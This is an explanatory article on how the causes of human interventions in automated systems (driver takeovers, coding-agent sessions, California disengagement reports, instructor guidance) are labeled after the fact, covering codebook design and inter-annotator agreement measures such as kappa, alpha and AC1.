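# Labeling the causes of human interventions after the fact, and how reliable the labels are

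## What does it mean to label the cause of an intervention?

Many automated systems work under the supervision of a person, called the overseer, who can step in. An overseer intervenes when they stop, override, correct or take over from the system while it is working. For example, a driver might press the brake to end automated driving, or a programmer might tell a coding agent to undo what it has just done.

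Whoever runs the system usually keeps an intervention log, which records interventions along with surrounding data such as video, system state, messages and timestamps. The log shows that the overseer stepped in and roughly when, but usually not why. Anyone who needs the reason has to work it out afterwards and assign the intervention to a category, called the cause label. The annotator, who assigns this label, may be the overseer, a language model, or an outside reviewer who did not carry out the intervention and works from the recording.

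Labeling the cause of an intervention is hard because "Why did this happen?" has more than one meaning, and the log often lacks the evidence needed to answer it.

### What a log holds and what it lacks

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents a dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with partial automation, in which the car controls speed and steering while the driver stays responsible. Each takeover is recorded in a 20-second clip centered on the moment the assistance switched off, with video of the road ahead, the car's speed and acceleration, steering and pedal inputs, the status of the assistance system and the car's own data on the vehicle in front. The clips include no view of the cabin and no statement from the driver, so a reviewer cannot see where the driver was looking.

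The logged moment also tends to come slightly late. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act while the assistance was still on. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, but whatever prompted the driver came earlier still. In a few cases, it is unclear even who ended the automated driving. Among 308 switches from assisted to manual driving that Wang and Zhou modeled in detail, 12 show no driver input from ten seconds before the switch to two seconds after it. They write that input timing "does not identify the initiating cause of every exit".

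Logs of software agents have different gaps from driving clips. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, programs built on language models that edit files and run commands on request. A session log contains the developer's messages, the agent's replies and traces of the agent's actions. Unlike the driving clips, it includes the exact words of any objection the developer typed. But a developer who silently rejects the output or fixes the file by hand leaves nothing in the chat. The log may also lack the project files that would explain what went wrong. Tang and colleagues used a language model to extract episodes of friction from the sessions. When they checked 100 of its records by hand, they found that it sometimes blamed the agent for a failure based on context that wasn't in the log.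 A second automated pass removed records with weak support, for this and other reasons, and kept 16,118 of 29,896.

### Trigger, root cause and stated reason

Suppose a test car is driving itself behind a van on a residential street, with a safety driver at the wheel. Through the side window, the driver sees a child at the kerb and brakes. The car's camera points forward and never records the child. The log contains only video of the van, the distance to it, the brake press and the end of automated driving. Two outside reviewers look at the clip. One labels the event "following too closely" because the gap to the van was shrinking when the driver braked. The other notices a stop sign further up the street and labels the event "planned stop".

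The trigger is the event or perception that immediately prompted the overseer to act, in this case the sight of the child. The root cause is the earlier fault or condition without which the overseer would not have needed to intervene. Here it is the lack of a camera covering the kerb, which left the car unable to slow for the child by itself. The stated reason is what the overseer says prompted the intervention. If the driver tells a colleague at the end of the shift that a child was about to run into the road, that is the correct stated reason even if the child stood still the whole time.

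So the one press of the brake has three correct explanations, and an answer that is right for one question can be wrong for another. "Child at the kerb" is correct as the trigger but poor as the root cause, because children often stand at kerbs and a car that can detect them doesn't need to be overridden. "No side camera" is a sensible root cause, but the driver wasn't reacting to it.

The choice of root cause is somewhat flexible. The driver would not have braked without the child either, and perhaps not in a slower car. A less cautious driver might not have braked at all. Which of these conditions an annotator picks depends partly on what the label is for, and an engineer will probably pick the camera because the company can change it. There may also be no fault in the car. With a full view of the street, it might have correctly driven past a child who was standing still. In that case the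 driver's caution fully explains the intervention, and there is nothing to repair.

Real recordings can likewise show what happened without establishing why. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found 323 in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the car's logged data on the vehicle in front omitted the vehicle visible in the video, or recorded it late or inconsistently. That is a plausible reason the driver had to act, but the recordings do not show whether a sensor, the tracking software or the manufacturer's controller was at fault, and Wang and Zhou leave the question open.

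Tang and colleagues label the form of a breakdown separately from its cause. In one of their examples, a developer who wanted page navigation asked vaguely for pagination, and the agent took this to mean infinite scroll. The annotated cause was an underspecified instruction in 44.10% of the episodes with misread intent, so the root cause can lie with the overseer. Often the cause can't be identified from the log. The label was "Cannot Determine" for 26.85% of all episodes, meaning that the failure was clear from the conversation but its source was not. The share was 49.50% among episodes of faulty code, which makes sense because a developer who reports that something still does not work has described a symptom rather than its cause.

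### Why anyone wants the labels

Developers of automated systems want to learn from interventions because each one may mark a moment when a person judged the system's behavior to be wrong. But many interventions are not corrections, such as when a driver brakes to turn off toward home. About 60% of Wang and Zhou's clips were turns, lane changes, or stops for traffic lights and signs, and they set these aside to study takeovers during ordinary lane keeping and car following. They did this for analysis, but anyone choosing training examples has to do the same sorting. In the invented case, the label "planned stop" would remove the event, including the child, from the data.

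Labels also guide repairs. The label "following too closely" suggests a longer following distance, which would not have helped with the child. In the coding sessions, annotations attributed 15.36% of episodes to vague or inconsistent instructions and 36.49% to an agent's failure to follow a clear one. An interface that asks developers for missing details might reduce misunderstandings over vague requests but would not help with an agent that ignores clear ones. Tang and colleagues suggest running their pipeline continuously on live sessions to supply evaluation cases and signals for the teams that improve the models.

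Regulators also use the labels. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for testing autonomous vehicles in the state, used to require companies to file a yearly summary of disengagements, meaning cases in which the autonomous mode switched off because of a failure or because safety required the test driver to take over. Under that rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, the report had to name the party that initiated each disengagement and describe in plain language the facts that caused it. The DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, that no longer require disengagement reports. Its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists system failures among the new safety metrics. Companies had commented that disengagements often happen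 for discretionary or routine reasons, and the DMV accepted this point in its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

A test driver's takeover now goes into the monthly report only if the driver acted in response to a system failure, roughly a malfunction that keeps the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The company must then describe the underlying cause using set categories, which include software issues, hardware issues, weather and the actions of other road users. (The department had also considered asking for a primary and a secondary cause of every disengagement. The January draft from California DMV (2026) has that passage struck out.)

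A company now has to judge the cause of a takeover when deciding whether to report it, as well as in the report itself. If the company believes the braking behind the van was a planned stop, it has nothing to file. If it knows about the child, it has to decide whether a camera that works as designed but does not cover the kerb counts as a malfunction. The definition includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", and one could argue the case either way. A regulator who receives only the filed reports cannot check the takeovers that the company decided not to report.

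### Hidden cues, and why a learning system goes wrong on them

The child is a hidden cue, meaning information the overseer acted on that is missing from what the system observed or from the recording. A learner trained on the system's data makes mistakes when the system didn't observe the cue, and an outside reviewer makes mistakes when the recording lacks it. In the invented case, the child is missing from both. A cabin camera might have let the reviewer see the driver's head turn to the side, but it would not have helped the driving software.

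Behavioral cloning is the simplest way of learning from a person. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as supervised learning of a mapping from observed states to the expert's action. Here, the expert is the safety driver. The method learns whatever regularities connect the recorded state to the driver's action, and some of them may have nothing to do with the driver's reasons.

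In an invented example, a car is observed at 1,000 moments, half of them on school streets. The gap to the vehicle ahead is short in 400 of the 500 school-street moments and in 100 of the 500 moments on other roads. A child stands at the kerb in one in ten school-street moments, whatever the gap, and never on other roads. The driver brakes whenever a child is there and at no other time, which gives 40 brakings in the 500 short-gap moments and 10 in the 500 long-gap moments. Braking is four times as frequent at short gaps, although the gap plays no part in the driver's decision. A system trained only on the gap and the driver's action will learn to brake for short gaps.

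Adding the type of street to the data removes the false link, because on school streets the driver brakes in 10% of moments at either gap. But the learner would then know only that rate, and it would need information about the child to tell which moment in ten is the one with the child.

In the theory of imitation learning, the child is an unobserved confounder, a factor missing from the learner's data that can make recorded quantities and the expert's actions correlate when neither causes the other. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) treats variables that only the expert observes as a separate class and shows that they become additional confounders for the imitator. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls hidden factors that the expert can see privileged information, and partly addresses the problem by inferring something about them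 from the preceding history. The forward camera would have recorded a trace of the child's presence if the van had slowed while passing, but not if the van driver paid no attention to the child. A correct cause label would also help here, because the developer would then know that the driver had acted on something the camera could not show.

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence of how common hidden cues are in practice. Its dataset covers 173 drivers and includes road video, cabin video, vehicle signals, radar and location. Models must predict from five seconds of recording whether the driver will take back control within the next three. With pedal and steering inputs available, a standard model scored 0.478 on a scale where random guessing scored 0.120 and a perfect score is 1. When the researchers withheld those inputs and ended each recording at least one second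 before the driver acted, the score fell to 0.056, against 0.035 for guessing. Windows of 30 to 60 seconds and models that used the video did little better. Wang and colleagues conclude that missing information, rather than a weak model, limits the predictions.

This result doesn't prove that drivers respond to things outside the frame. Some takeovers follow from a plan only the driver knows, and the window was designed to exclude the last second, so it would miss a hazard that appeared then (though a half-second cut-off gave the same result). An annotator labeling afterwards can also use the rest of the clip. Still, these recordings are richer than most logs, and they contained little sign of the coming takeover before the driver moved.

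### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable if another annotator, or the same one a month later, would give the same event the same label. They are valid if they are true. The two reviewers of the braking clip gave different labels, and neither was right about the trigger, so their labels were neither reliable nor valid.

Reliability is the easier one to improve. Suppose the company tells its reviewers to ignore stop signs more than 50 meters away and to use "following too closely" whenever the gap to the vehicle ahead is shrinking as the driver brakes. Both reviewers now choose "following too closely", as would a third reviewer or a language model with the same instructions. They all agree, but they are all wrong about why the driver braked, because the clip does not show the child. Adding reviewers would not cancel out the error, since they would all be working from the same clip.

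Agreement still matters, because low agreement means that some of the labels are wrong. If two annotators give the same event incompatible triggers, at least one of them is mistaken.

Validity also depends on the claim a label makes. "Closing on the van" accurately describes the scene in the clip, and becomes false only when someone reads it as the driver's reason. Wang and Zhou state that their scenario labels describe the visible driving context around the intervention. Tang and colleagues do make claims about causes, and tested their model's labels against a standard that two researchers had settled by discussion. Like the model, the researchers had only the logs, so the test can show that the model labels a log much as an expert would, but not whether the expert's label matches the developer's reason. Checking that would have required asking the developers, which a study of public logs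 does not do.

For the braking clip, the safety driver could correct the label in one sentence, and footage from a side camera would also have been enough to correct it. Without either, the right label for the trigger is "cannot determine", which an annotator can choose only if the list of causes includes it.

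## How is a list of causes designed?

Annotators usually work from a codebook, a written list of categories with a definition of each, rules for the boundaries between them, and examples. Its writer decides which labels are available before anyone opens a recording. If the list for the braking clip offers only "following too closely", "planned stop" and "sensor fault", even a perfect annotator will get the trigger wrong.

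The person designing the list has to decide what counts as one event, how far back a cause may lie, whether an event can have several labels, what evidence a label needs, and what happens to events that fit no category. Some of these decisions are easy to make without noticing.

### What counts as one event, and when does it start?

The simplest rule counts each switch from automated to manual control as one event. Wang and Zhou used this rule to build their set of takeover clips, but they had to add to it. They ignored interruptions of less than a second in the assistance, merged switches repeated in quick succession, and required a minimum time in each state around the switch. Without these additions, one takeover could be counted as several events, and each would have to be labeled with a cause.

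A log marks the switch precisely, but drivers often act just before it, so Wang and Zhou also recorded when the driver first pressed the brake or turned the wheel. They left out the accelerator because its effect on the assistance differs between cars. Canceling with a button leaves no pedal or steering trace. The choice of starting point also slightly changes which events are included. One of their analyses, of cars closing in on the vehicle ahead, has 308 takeovers when the switch is used and 316 when the first pedal press is used.

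Both moments are too late for a cause label, because the trigger came before them. An annotation scheme from outside driving addresses this problem. In *FLUID*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied recordings in which a human instructor watches another person's task through a head-mounted camera and guides them by voice. The instructors are guiding people rather than overseeing an AI system, but the annotators also have to work out why someone stepped in. When an instructor speaks up unprompted, the annotators mark the first sign that help may be needed, the moment when the evidence becomes sufficient, and the last moment when the help would still be useful.

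In one session, a user picks up a fork for a step that needs a knife. The first sign of the mistake appears at 81.20 seconds, the fork becomes identifiable at 82.84, and the instructor starts the correction at 83.35. By 85.38, the user is reaching for the knife. A log of only the instructor's speech would start after all the evidence of the mistake had appeared.

Language models first proposed these times, and human annotators then reviewed every proposal in 43 sessions. The median correction was 2.95 seconds for the first sign, 1.46 for sufficient evidence and 0.95 for the last useful moment. So the start of an event seems harder to place than its end, at least for these models.

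The writer of the list also has to decide which events need a cause. Wang and Zhou used signals such as steering and speed to flag planned maneuvers, and reviewers then watched the full clips. They set aside 4,192 turns, 3,090 stops for traffic lights and signs, 2,581 lane changes and 254 clips they labeled "atypical". After a final manual check, 6,206 takeovers remained. The criteria describe what a reviewer can see. For example, a turn signal alone doesn't count as a lane change, and a gentle bend doesn't count as a turn.

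These criteria are sensible, but they rely on a visible maneuver to identify the driver's intention. For example, clear deceleration toward a stop sign counts as a traffic-control stop even if the driver braked for something else.

California's reporting rules define an event partly by its cause. The former rule in the California Code of Regulations covered only failures and cases where safety required a takeover. But when the California DMV explained why it had dropped the rule, it described the rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. If the regulator could read its own rule in two ways, companies probably did too, so their counts may not be comparable.

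The current rule, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, requires companies to report a system failure even if a simulation predicts that the car would have avoided a crash without human intervention.

Under a separate requirement, companies must report hard braking by the automated system, whether or not anyone judges that the system failed. The braking must exceed 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and take at least 3 meters per second off the speed, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. If the system brakes at 6 meters per second squared from 15 to 11 meters per second on such a road, the braking lasts two thirds of a second and qualifies. Two people with the same data should always agree on whether an event counts. But the rule covers only braking by the system, so it would miss the safety driver's braking behind the van.

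### How far back should the cause lie?

Wang and Zhou traced causes back only to the visible scene. To review safety-critical takeovers, they screened 5,781 events using nine indicators, such as a projected time to collision of under two seconds or unusually fast steering. They then labeled the 749 selected events by context. Besides the cases of a car closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, they labeled 122 sharp curves, 107 cases with a large or very close vehicle nearby and 82 sudden cut-ins.

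The labels leave open which component was at fault, since the recordings don't show which vehicle the manufacturer's system had chosen to follow. An annotator therefore can't distinguish a vehicle that the system missed from one that it detected and ignored. As a result, an engineer can't determine from the labels what to repair.

A company that tests its own cars has the internal data, but it also has an interest in how the cause is described. California's former rule required companies to report the facts behind each disengagement in their own words. The examples it gave were all outside the car: weather, road surface or traffic conditions, construction, emergencies, and accidents or collisions.

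The companies were all answering the same question, but they did not limit themselves to the list. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) gives samples from their reports. Volkswagen wrote "Planner not ready" and Tesla wrote "Follower Output Invalid", which both point to a part of the software. Waymo's "Disengage for a software discrepancy" rules out a mechanical fault but adds little else. Uber's "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion" describes the driver's attitude but not what the driver saw.

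Zhang and colleagues turned this text into categories. Three student workers marked the words in a description that named a cause and the words that named an effect, and assigned the cause to a category. In "driver disengagement due to planning discrepancy", for instance, the effect is the disengagement, and the cause is the discrepancy, which belongs to planning. The researchers then trained a language model to do the same. Their taxonomy has three groups:

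- The AV system, meaning the automated vehicle itself, with perception, localization and mapping, planning, control, and a general system category.
- Human factors, which cover the car's own driver, other drivers and their vehicles.
- Environmental factors and others.

In the reports from 2014 to 2020, test drivers initiated more than 80% of disengagements, and errors in the system's perception, localization, planning or control accounted for more than 75%. Both figures can be right, because the person who acts is separate from the fault that led to the action. But the 75% is based on the companies' own descriptions. If a company called a driver's nervousness a "planning discrepancy", the disengagement went into the database as a planning error, and even careful annotators could not have detected the mistake.

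Cleaning the data added another distortion. The researchers removed descriptions of fewer than five words to reduce noise. This rule excludes "Planner not ready" but keeps "Disengage for a software discrepancy", which has exactly five words and is less informative. They also excluded records from Apple and Uber that repeated the same wording. This left 14,282 reports, and the companies with the least varied descriptions have the least influence on the result.

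Zhang and colleagues had to reconcile report formats that varied between years and companies. Companies, which had an interest in reporting less, called the reporting burdensome, but California DMV also concluded that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. In February 2026, two months before it adopted the new rules, California DMV (2026) released reports for a year in which test vehicles had covered more than 9 million miles.

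Reporting under the new rules becomes mandatory 120 days after they take effect. The table shows what changes.

| | Former rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers covered | The technology failed, or safe operation required the driver to take over | The test driver took over in response to a system failure |
| Reports due | Yearly | Monthly |
| Location | Type of road | Coordinates |
| Causes listed | Weather; road surface or traffic conditions; construction; emergencies; accidents or collisions | The same, plus type of software issue, type of hardware issue, actions of other road users, and loss of communication |
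| Description | Plain language | Plain language |

The California DMV can also ask for sensor data from up to 30 seconds before a failure, along with camera footage, to check a company's account of a reported takeover.

The current list mixes circumstances with faults. Suppose heavy rain blinds a sensor that should have worked in rain. "Weather conditions" correctly describes the circumstance, and "type of hardware issue" correctly describes the fault. The rule uses the plural "underlying causes", so a company could give both, but the list includes no instruction to do so. A company that gives only the weather makes its hardware look better than one that gives both. The same regulations also require companies that apply to test without a driver to describe "all contributing factors" of each failure in the previous year, which leaves less room for choice.

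### Where the search for a cause stops

Every cause has causes of its own, so anyone looking for a root cause has to stop somewhere. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990) that nothing in the events themselves determines where the search should end. Analysts trace back from the accident and stop when the information runs out, when they reach something familiar enough to accept as an explanation, or when they reach something they know how to fix. Where they stop also depends on their purpose, and someone who wants to assign responsibility tends to stop at a person who could have acted otherwise.

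In the braking case, the missing camera has causes of its own. Perhaps no camera covered the kerb because the company had chosen a cheaper set of sensors, perhaps because nobody had listed children at kerbs among the situations the car must handle. An engineer stops tracing causes at the camera, while the person who writes the requirements might stop at the missing entry in that list. A trainer of safety drivers, who can change neither, might stop at the driver's caution.

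The list can determine where an annotator stops looking for causes. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel argue in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009) that the causes an investigation finds reflect its manual's assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter, and that these causes then become the problems to fix. Their evidence is the text of eight accident investigation manuals. A direct test would be to give investigators different manuals for the same accident and compare the causes they find.

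California's reports offer something close to that test, since several teams have analyzed them with different schemes. Zhang and colleagues summarize the earlier results. One team found that planning problems and software or hardware discrepancies were the most frequent causes of disengagements initiated by the system. Another attributed disengagements to perception, decision and control errors in the machine-learning components. A third used statistical models to look for underlying causes and found that having too few sensors made disengagements significantly more likely. These findings don't contradict one another, and the schemes can't explain every difference because the teams also covered different years. Still, the studies would lead readers to different conclusions about what to fix.

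A study of remote driving shows the same effect within a single scheme. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, analyzed sessions in Las Vegas in which 25 trainees drove cars over a network connection from a control station, while a safety driver sat in the car. The safety driver was overriding a human, so these are not interventions in an automated system, but the labeling afterwards from video works in the same way. The researchers sorted 183 interventions into six categories:

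- braked too late for signs (19.13%)
- a traffic light turned red (7.65%)
- impatient toward other road users or obstacles (37.7%)
- left the lane to the left
- left the lane to the right (22.40% for both directions together)
- other

Before labeling, Hans and Adamy removed every intervention that they attributed to a technical failure or to the misbehavior of other road users. The filter makes sense for improving training, which was their purpose, but it means that every remaining cause is an error by the trainee. They then contrast remote driving, where human perception and decision errors dominate, with automated driving, where technical limits do. The study can't support the claim about remote driving, because that result follows from the filter. Hans also works for Vay, the company whose system the trainees were driving. That doesn't make the labels wrong, but a category for faults in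 the system would have needed the closest scrutiny.

### One label or several?

Wang and Zhou allowed several context labels per event. Their 749 safety-critical takeovers carry 870 labels, not counting one that marks a subtype. A cut-in on a sharp curve can count as both a cut-in and a sharp curve, but the shares then add up to more than 100%, and the totals don't show which of the two mattered. Hans and Adamy's counts are consistent with a single label for each intervention. Using a single label makes the shares add up to 100%, but it hides any case in which a trainee braked late at a sign because of another car.

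When several labels fit but annotators may give only one, they need a rule for choosing. Zhao and colleagues have 13 categories for what an instructor says, and annotators check them in a fixed order and take the first that fits. An utterance that corrects a mistake counts as a correction even if it also answers a question. Other rules separate similar categories. "Be careful not to add too much salt" is advice because there is no error yet, while "You added too much salt" is a correction. Such rules should make annotators more consistent, but a fixed order also treats some categories as more important than others, in this case correcting mistakes over answering questions.

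Labels proposed for the same field often answer different questions. Zhao and colleagues give each question its own field: one for the evidence that prompted the instructor, one for the type of trigger, and one for whether the intervention was necessary. A codebook for the braking clip could likewise have separate fields for the visible scene ("closing on the van"), the driver's stated reason ("child at the kerb") and the fault ("no side camera"), so annotators wouldn't have to choose among them. An annotator who has only the clip would fill in the first field and leave the other two open. Separate fields take more work for each event, and some will often stay empty.

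### What evidence does a label need?

A definition that refers to something in the recording is easier to apply than one that refers to a state of mind. The largest category in the remote-driving scheme is called "impatient", but it is defined as the trainee not responding in time to other road users or objects. A trainee who never saw a cyclist fits this definition without being impatient. Someone who read only the name would teach patience, although some of these trainees may have needed practice scanning the road.

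The same study also has an example of good evidence, because the trainees had to announce what they were about to do so that the safety driver could follow along. Among trainees with less than 200 kilometers of experience, there were 27 cases of late braking for signs or traffic lights. In 25 of them, the trainee had called out the sign or light before failing to brake hard enough. The labels can therefore separate trainees who overlooked a sign from those who saw it and misjudged the braking. Most intervention logs have no record of what the person noticed, though asking overseers to say it aloud would be an easy way to get one.

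Zhao and colleagues set the strictest rule for evidence. For each intervention, the annotator must link the smallest set of earlier words, actions or visible states that justifies it. Later footage may show that a problem persisted, but annotators may not use it to claim that there was already enough evidence earlier.

The link also determines whether the intervention was necessary, optional or excluded. It is necessary if the user would otherwise have made a mistake, become stuck or lacked information they needed. It is optional if the user would have managed anyway, as when an instructor says "Great" after a correct pour. Annotators exclude an intervention if it is unrelated to the task or relies on knowledge that nobody could get from the camera view, the conversation or the task instructions.

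The child at the kerb would fall under that last clause. The exclusion is right for Zhao and colleagues because they use the labels to score AI assistants, and it would be unfair to penalize an assistant for missing something it couldn't see. A car company that made the same exclusion would lose one of the most useful events in its log, because that event would show where the sensors fall short. The company could keep the category and send its events to the sensor engineers.

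A recording cannot show whether an intervention labeled "necessary" was actually needed, since nobody sees what would have happened without it. Hans and Adamy included only cases in which the safety driver "appropriately assumed control", but acknowledged that they could not say whether the trainee's error would have led to danger. In the guidance study, fixed rules settled 78.1% of the statuses in the fully reviewed sessions, and people set 13.7%. Under these rules, an intervention that responds to an error always counts as necessary, even if the user was about to notice the error anyway. That is a reasonable convention, but it means that "necessary" mostly describes the type of situation.

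Evidence from moments without an intervention can also test a label. In sessions where users worked at their own pace from a recipe, Zhao and colleagues looked at 418 completed steps. Instructors said nothing after 69.6% of them and gave necessary guidance after only 12.9%. "The user finished a step" therefore explains little about why an instructor spoke, even when it is true of every case in which one did. (In sessions that instructors led step by step, necessary guidance followed 65.9% of completed steps.)

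The same check applies to "following too closely". If the gap to the vehicle ahead often shrinks just as much when the driver does nothing, the shrinking gap is a weak explanation for the one time the driver braked. Wang and Zhou sampled such moments from the same drivers and found that takeovers were more likely when the car was closing in faster than their model of human driving predicted. Adding this measure improved their predictions only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They add that the measure doesn't establish what any driver was reacting to.

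### When may an annotator choose "other" or "cannot determine"?

"Other" means that the cause is clear but not on the list, and "cannot determine" means that the evidence doesn't settle the cause. Many "other" labels show that the list is missing causes, while many "cannot determine" labels show that the recordings don't contain enough information. If a codebook merges the two labels, its users can't tell which problem they have. Wang and Zhou's "atypical" group, for example, combines unusual scenes and data errors with clips that have insufficient evidence.

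Some schemes have no label for an unknown cause. In the remote-driving study, the four themes with reported shares leave about 13% of interventions for "other", and the definition of that category still assumes that the trainee's driving was the reason. Zhang and colleagues have "other" and the general system category, but no "unknown". They criticize an earlier keyword-matching method because it could leave many cases unknown. But "unknown" is the correct label for a record like "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion", and a method that always assigns a cause would have to invent one. The seven-cause scheme for coding agents that Tang and colleagues use does have a "Cannot Determine" label.

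California's current list also lacks an entry for an unknown cause. A report is due around the middle of the following month, so a company has about two weeks to explain a failure that happens on the last day of a month. Engineers may well need longer to trace a rare software fault. The company can admit its uncertainty in the plain-language description, but anyone who counts only the categories won't see it. The rule for hard braking is better because, when a company states what type of object the system perceived as the reason to brake, one of the options is "no recognized object".

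An annotator with a "cannot determine" option may overuse it, since it is the quickest way through a difficult clip. One remedy is to ask why the cause can't be determined. Zhao and colleagues let annotators record that they found no trigger, rate their confidence in the link, and flag missing evidence, evidence for competing triggers, or uncertain boundaries. For the braking clip, an annotator could write "cannot determine: no view of the kerb or the driver". If the same note appears on hundreds of clips, the company knows which camera would make the next batch easier to label.

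## How is agreement between annotators measured?

Researchers test whether a codebook gives reproducible labels by having two or more annotators label the same events independently and comparing the results. The standard formulas for agreement can give very different values for the same labels, and they differ most when one label is far more common than the rest. Interventions usually have this imbalance, because overseers leave the system alone most of the time and many causes on a list are rare.

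Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, published labels that illustrate the problem well. Three trained annotators read the record of a single run in which a Claude model took 56 actions to fix a bug in astropy, a software library for astronomers. They marked the actions at which an overseer should have stepped in. Nobody had intervened in the run, so they were judging where an intervention was needed rather than explaining one that took place.

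The annotators could mark each action with any of three types of intervention. "Pause" meant the agent should stop, for example because it was about to repeat a failing strategy. "Reflect" meant it should consider alternatives, for example when it kept rerunning tests without changing its approach. "Clarify" meant it was confused but acting as if it were certain. Each type includes a reason for stepping in, so it resembles a cause label. Annotators were told that interventions should be the exception.

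### Four measures for one pair of annotators

Annotator A flagged 8 actions and annotator B flagged 6, and 3 of these were flagged by both. So A alone flagged 5 actions, B alone flagged 3, and neither flagged the other 45.

Percent agreement is the share of items to which both annotators gave the same label. A and B both flagged 3 actions and both left 45 unflagged, so they agreed on 48 of 56, or 0.857. But someone who flagged nothing would have had the same percent agreement with A, because A left 48 actions unflagged.

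Percent agreement also depends on the number of labels. Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that annotators who choose at random between two equally likely labels agree half the time, and with three labels a third of the time. Percentages from codebooks with different numbers of labels are therefore hard to compare.

The other three measures correct for chance. Each can take this form:

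coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. The measures differ in how they define chance agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance if each annotator assigned labels at random at their own overall rate. A flagged 8 of the 56 actions and B flagged 6. At those rates, they would both flag an action with probability 0.0153 and both leave it unflagged with probability 0.7653, so chance agreement is 0.7806. Observed agreement is 0.8571, so kappa is (0.8571 − 0.7806) / (1 − 0.7806) = 0.349.

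Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For alpha, chance means drawing two labels at random from the pool of all annotators' labels. A and B gave 112 labels, 14 of them flags. Two labels drawn from that pool differ with probability (2 × 14 × 98) / (112 × 111) = 0.2207. A and B differed on 8 of 56 actions, a rate of 0.1429, so alpha is 1 − 0.1429/0.2207 = 0.353. Krippendorff (2011) shows in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* that the same calculation works for any number of annotators and for data with missing labels.

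Kappa and alpha are almost equal here, but they respond differently to annotators who flag at different rates. Suppose A had flagged 11 actions and B only 3, all of them among A's 11. They would still agree on 48 actions, and alpha would still be 0.353, but kappa would rise to 0.376 because people who flag at such different rates would agree less often by chance. Artstein and Poesio recommend measures with a pooled distribution, such as alpha, for testing whether a labeling procedure is reproducible. In most projects one person labels each item and a second labels only a sample as a check, so a difference in their flagging rates is part of the unreliability.

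Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that annotators guess only on the items they are unsure about and label the rest correctly, so AC1 corrects only for guesses. Because nobody can see which labels were guesses, Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the labels are spread, as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items flagged. Guesses would match by luck half the time, so chance agreement is 2p(1 − p). For A and B, p is 0.125 and chance agreement is 0.2188, which gives an AC1 of 0.817.

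With more than two categories, chance agreement in AC1 is the sum of p(1 − p) over all categories, divided by the number of categories minus one. Listing causes in the codebook that nobody uses can therefore raise AC1. Adding an unused third category to the labels of A and B would raise it from 0.817 to 0.840, while kappa and alpha would stay the same.

### Why rare labels pull the measures apart

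A and B placed 14 flags between them, 6 of them on actions that both flagged, so their agreement on flagged actions alone is 6/14, or 0.43. Kappa is fairly close to this figure when flags are rare. Artstein and Poesio derive the relationship for two annotators who use the rare label equally often. With 7 flags each and 3 in common, kappa is 3/7 minus a small correction of 4/49, or 0.347. The 45 actions that neither flagged make up most of the percent agreement but barely affect kappa.

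In *High agreement but low Kappa*, Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described the paradox that raters can agree on most cases and still have a low kappa. Gwet gives an extreme example in which two raters look for a trait in 125 people, both find it in 118, and disagree about the other 7. They agree in 94.4% of cases, yet kappa is slightly below zero. Gwet attributes this to kappa's formula, which treats every label as a possible guess even when the raters seem to have had little trouble. AC1 for the same data is 0.94.

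Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified because reliability means being able to tell the categories apart. When nearly everything belongs to one category, even annotators who label indiscriminately will agree most of the time. In Gwet's example, the raters never agreed that anyone lacked the trait.

Artstein and Poesio's argument is more convincing for interventions, as the labels from the third annotator, C, show. C flagged 15 actions. Modgil reports the kappas in this table, and the other columns can be calculated from the published counts.

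| Pair | Actions both flagged | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on flagged actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 0.857 | 0.349 | 0.817 | 0.43 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.696 | 0.092 | 0.549 | 0.26 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.625 | −0.181 | 0.461 | 0.00 |

B and C never flagged the same action, yet their AC1 is 0.461. An imaginary annotator who flagged nothing would have an AC1 of 0.835 with A, which is higher than B's AC1 with A.

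AC1 gives a fair idea of how similar two annotators' labels are on a typical action, but a company reads its log to learn about the few actions where something went wrong. Gwet's assumption that every confident label is correct also fits this task poorly. It implies that two annotators can disagree only when at least one is guessing, but with cause labels, both can be confident and disagree because they read the codebook differently.

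A study of interventions should report kappa or alpha together with the raw counts, including how many items each annotator flagged and how many they flagged in common, so that readers can calculate the other measures of agreement.

### What the third annotator does to the result

Three annotators give three pairwise comparisons per action, or 168 for the whole run. The annotators disagreed in 46 of these, a rate of 0.2738. The rate expected by chance is 0.2874, so alpha for the location of interventions is 0.047. No action received a flag from all three annotators, and only six received flags from two.

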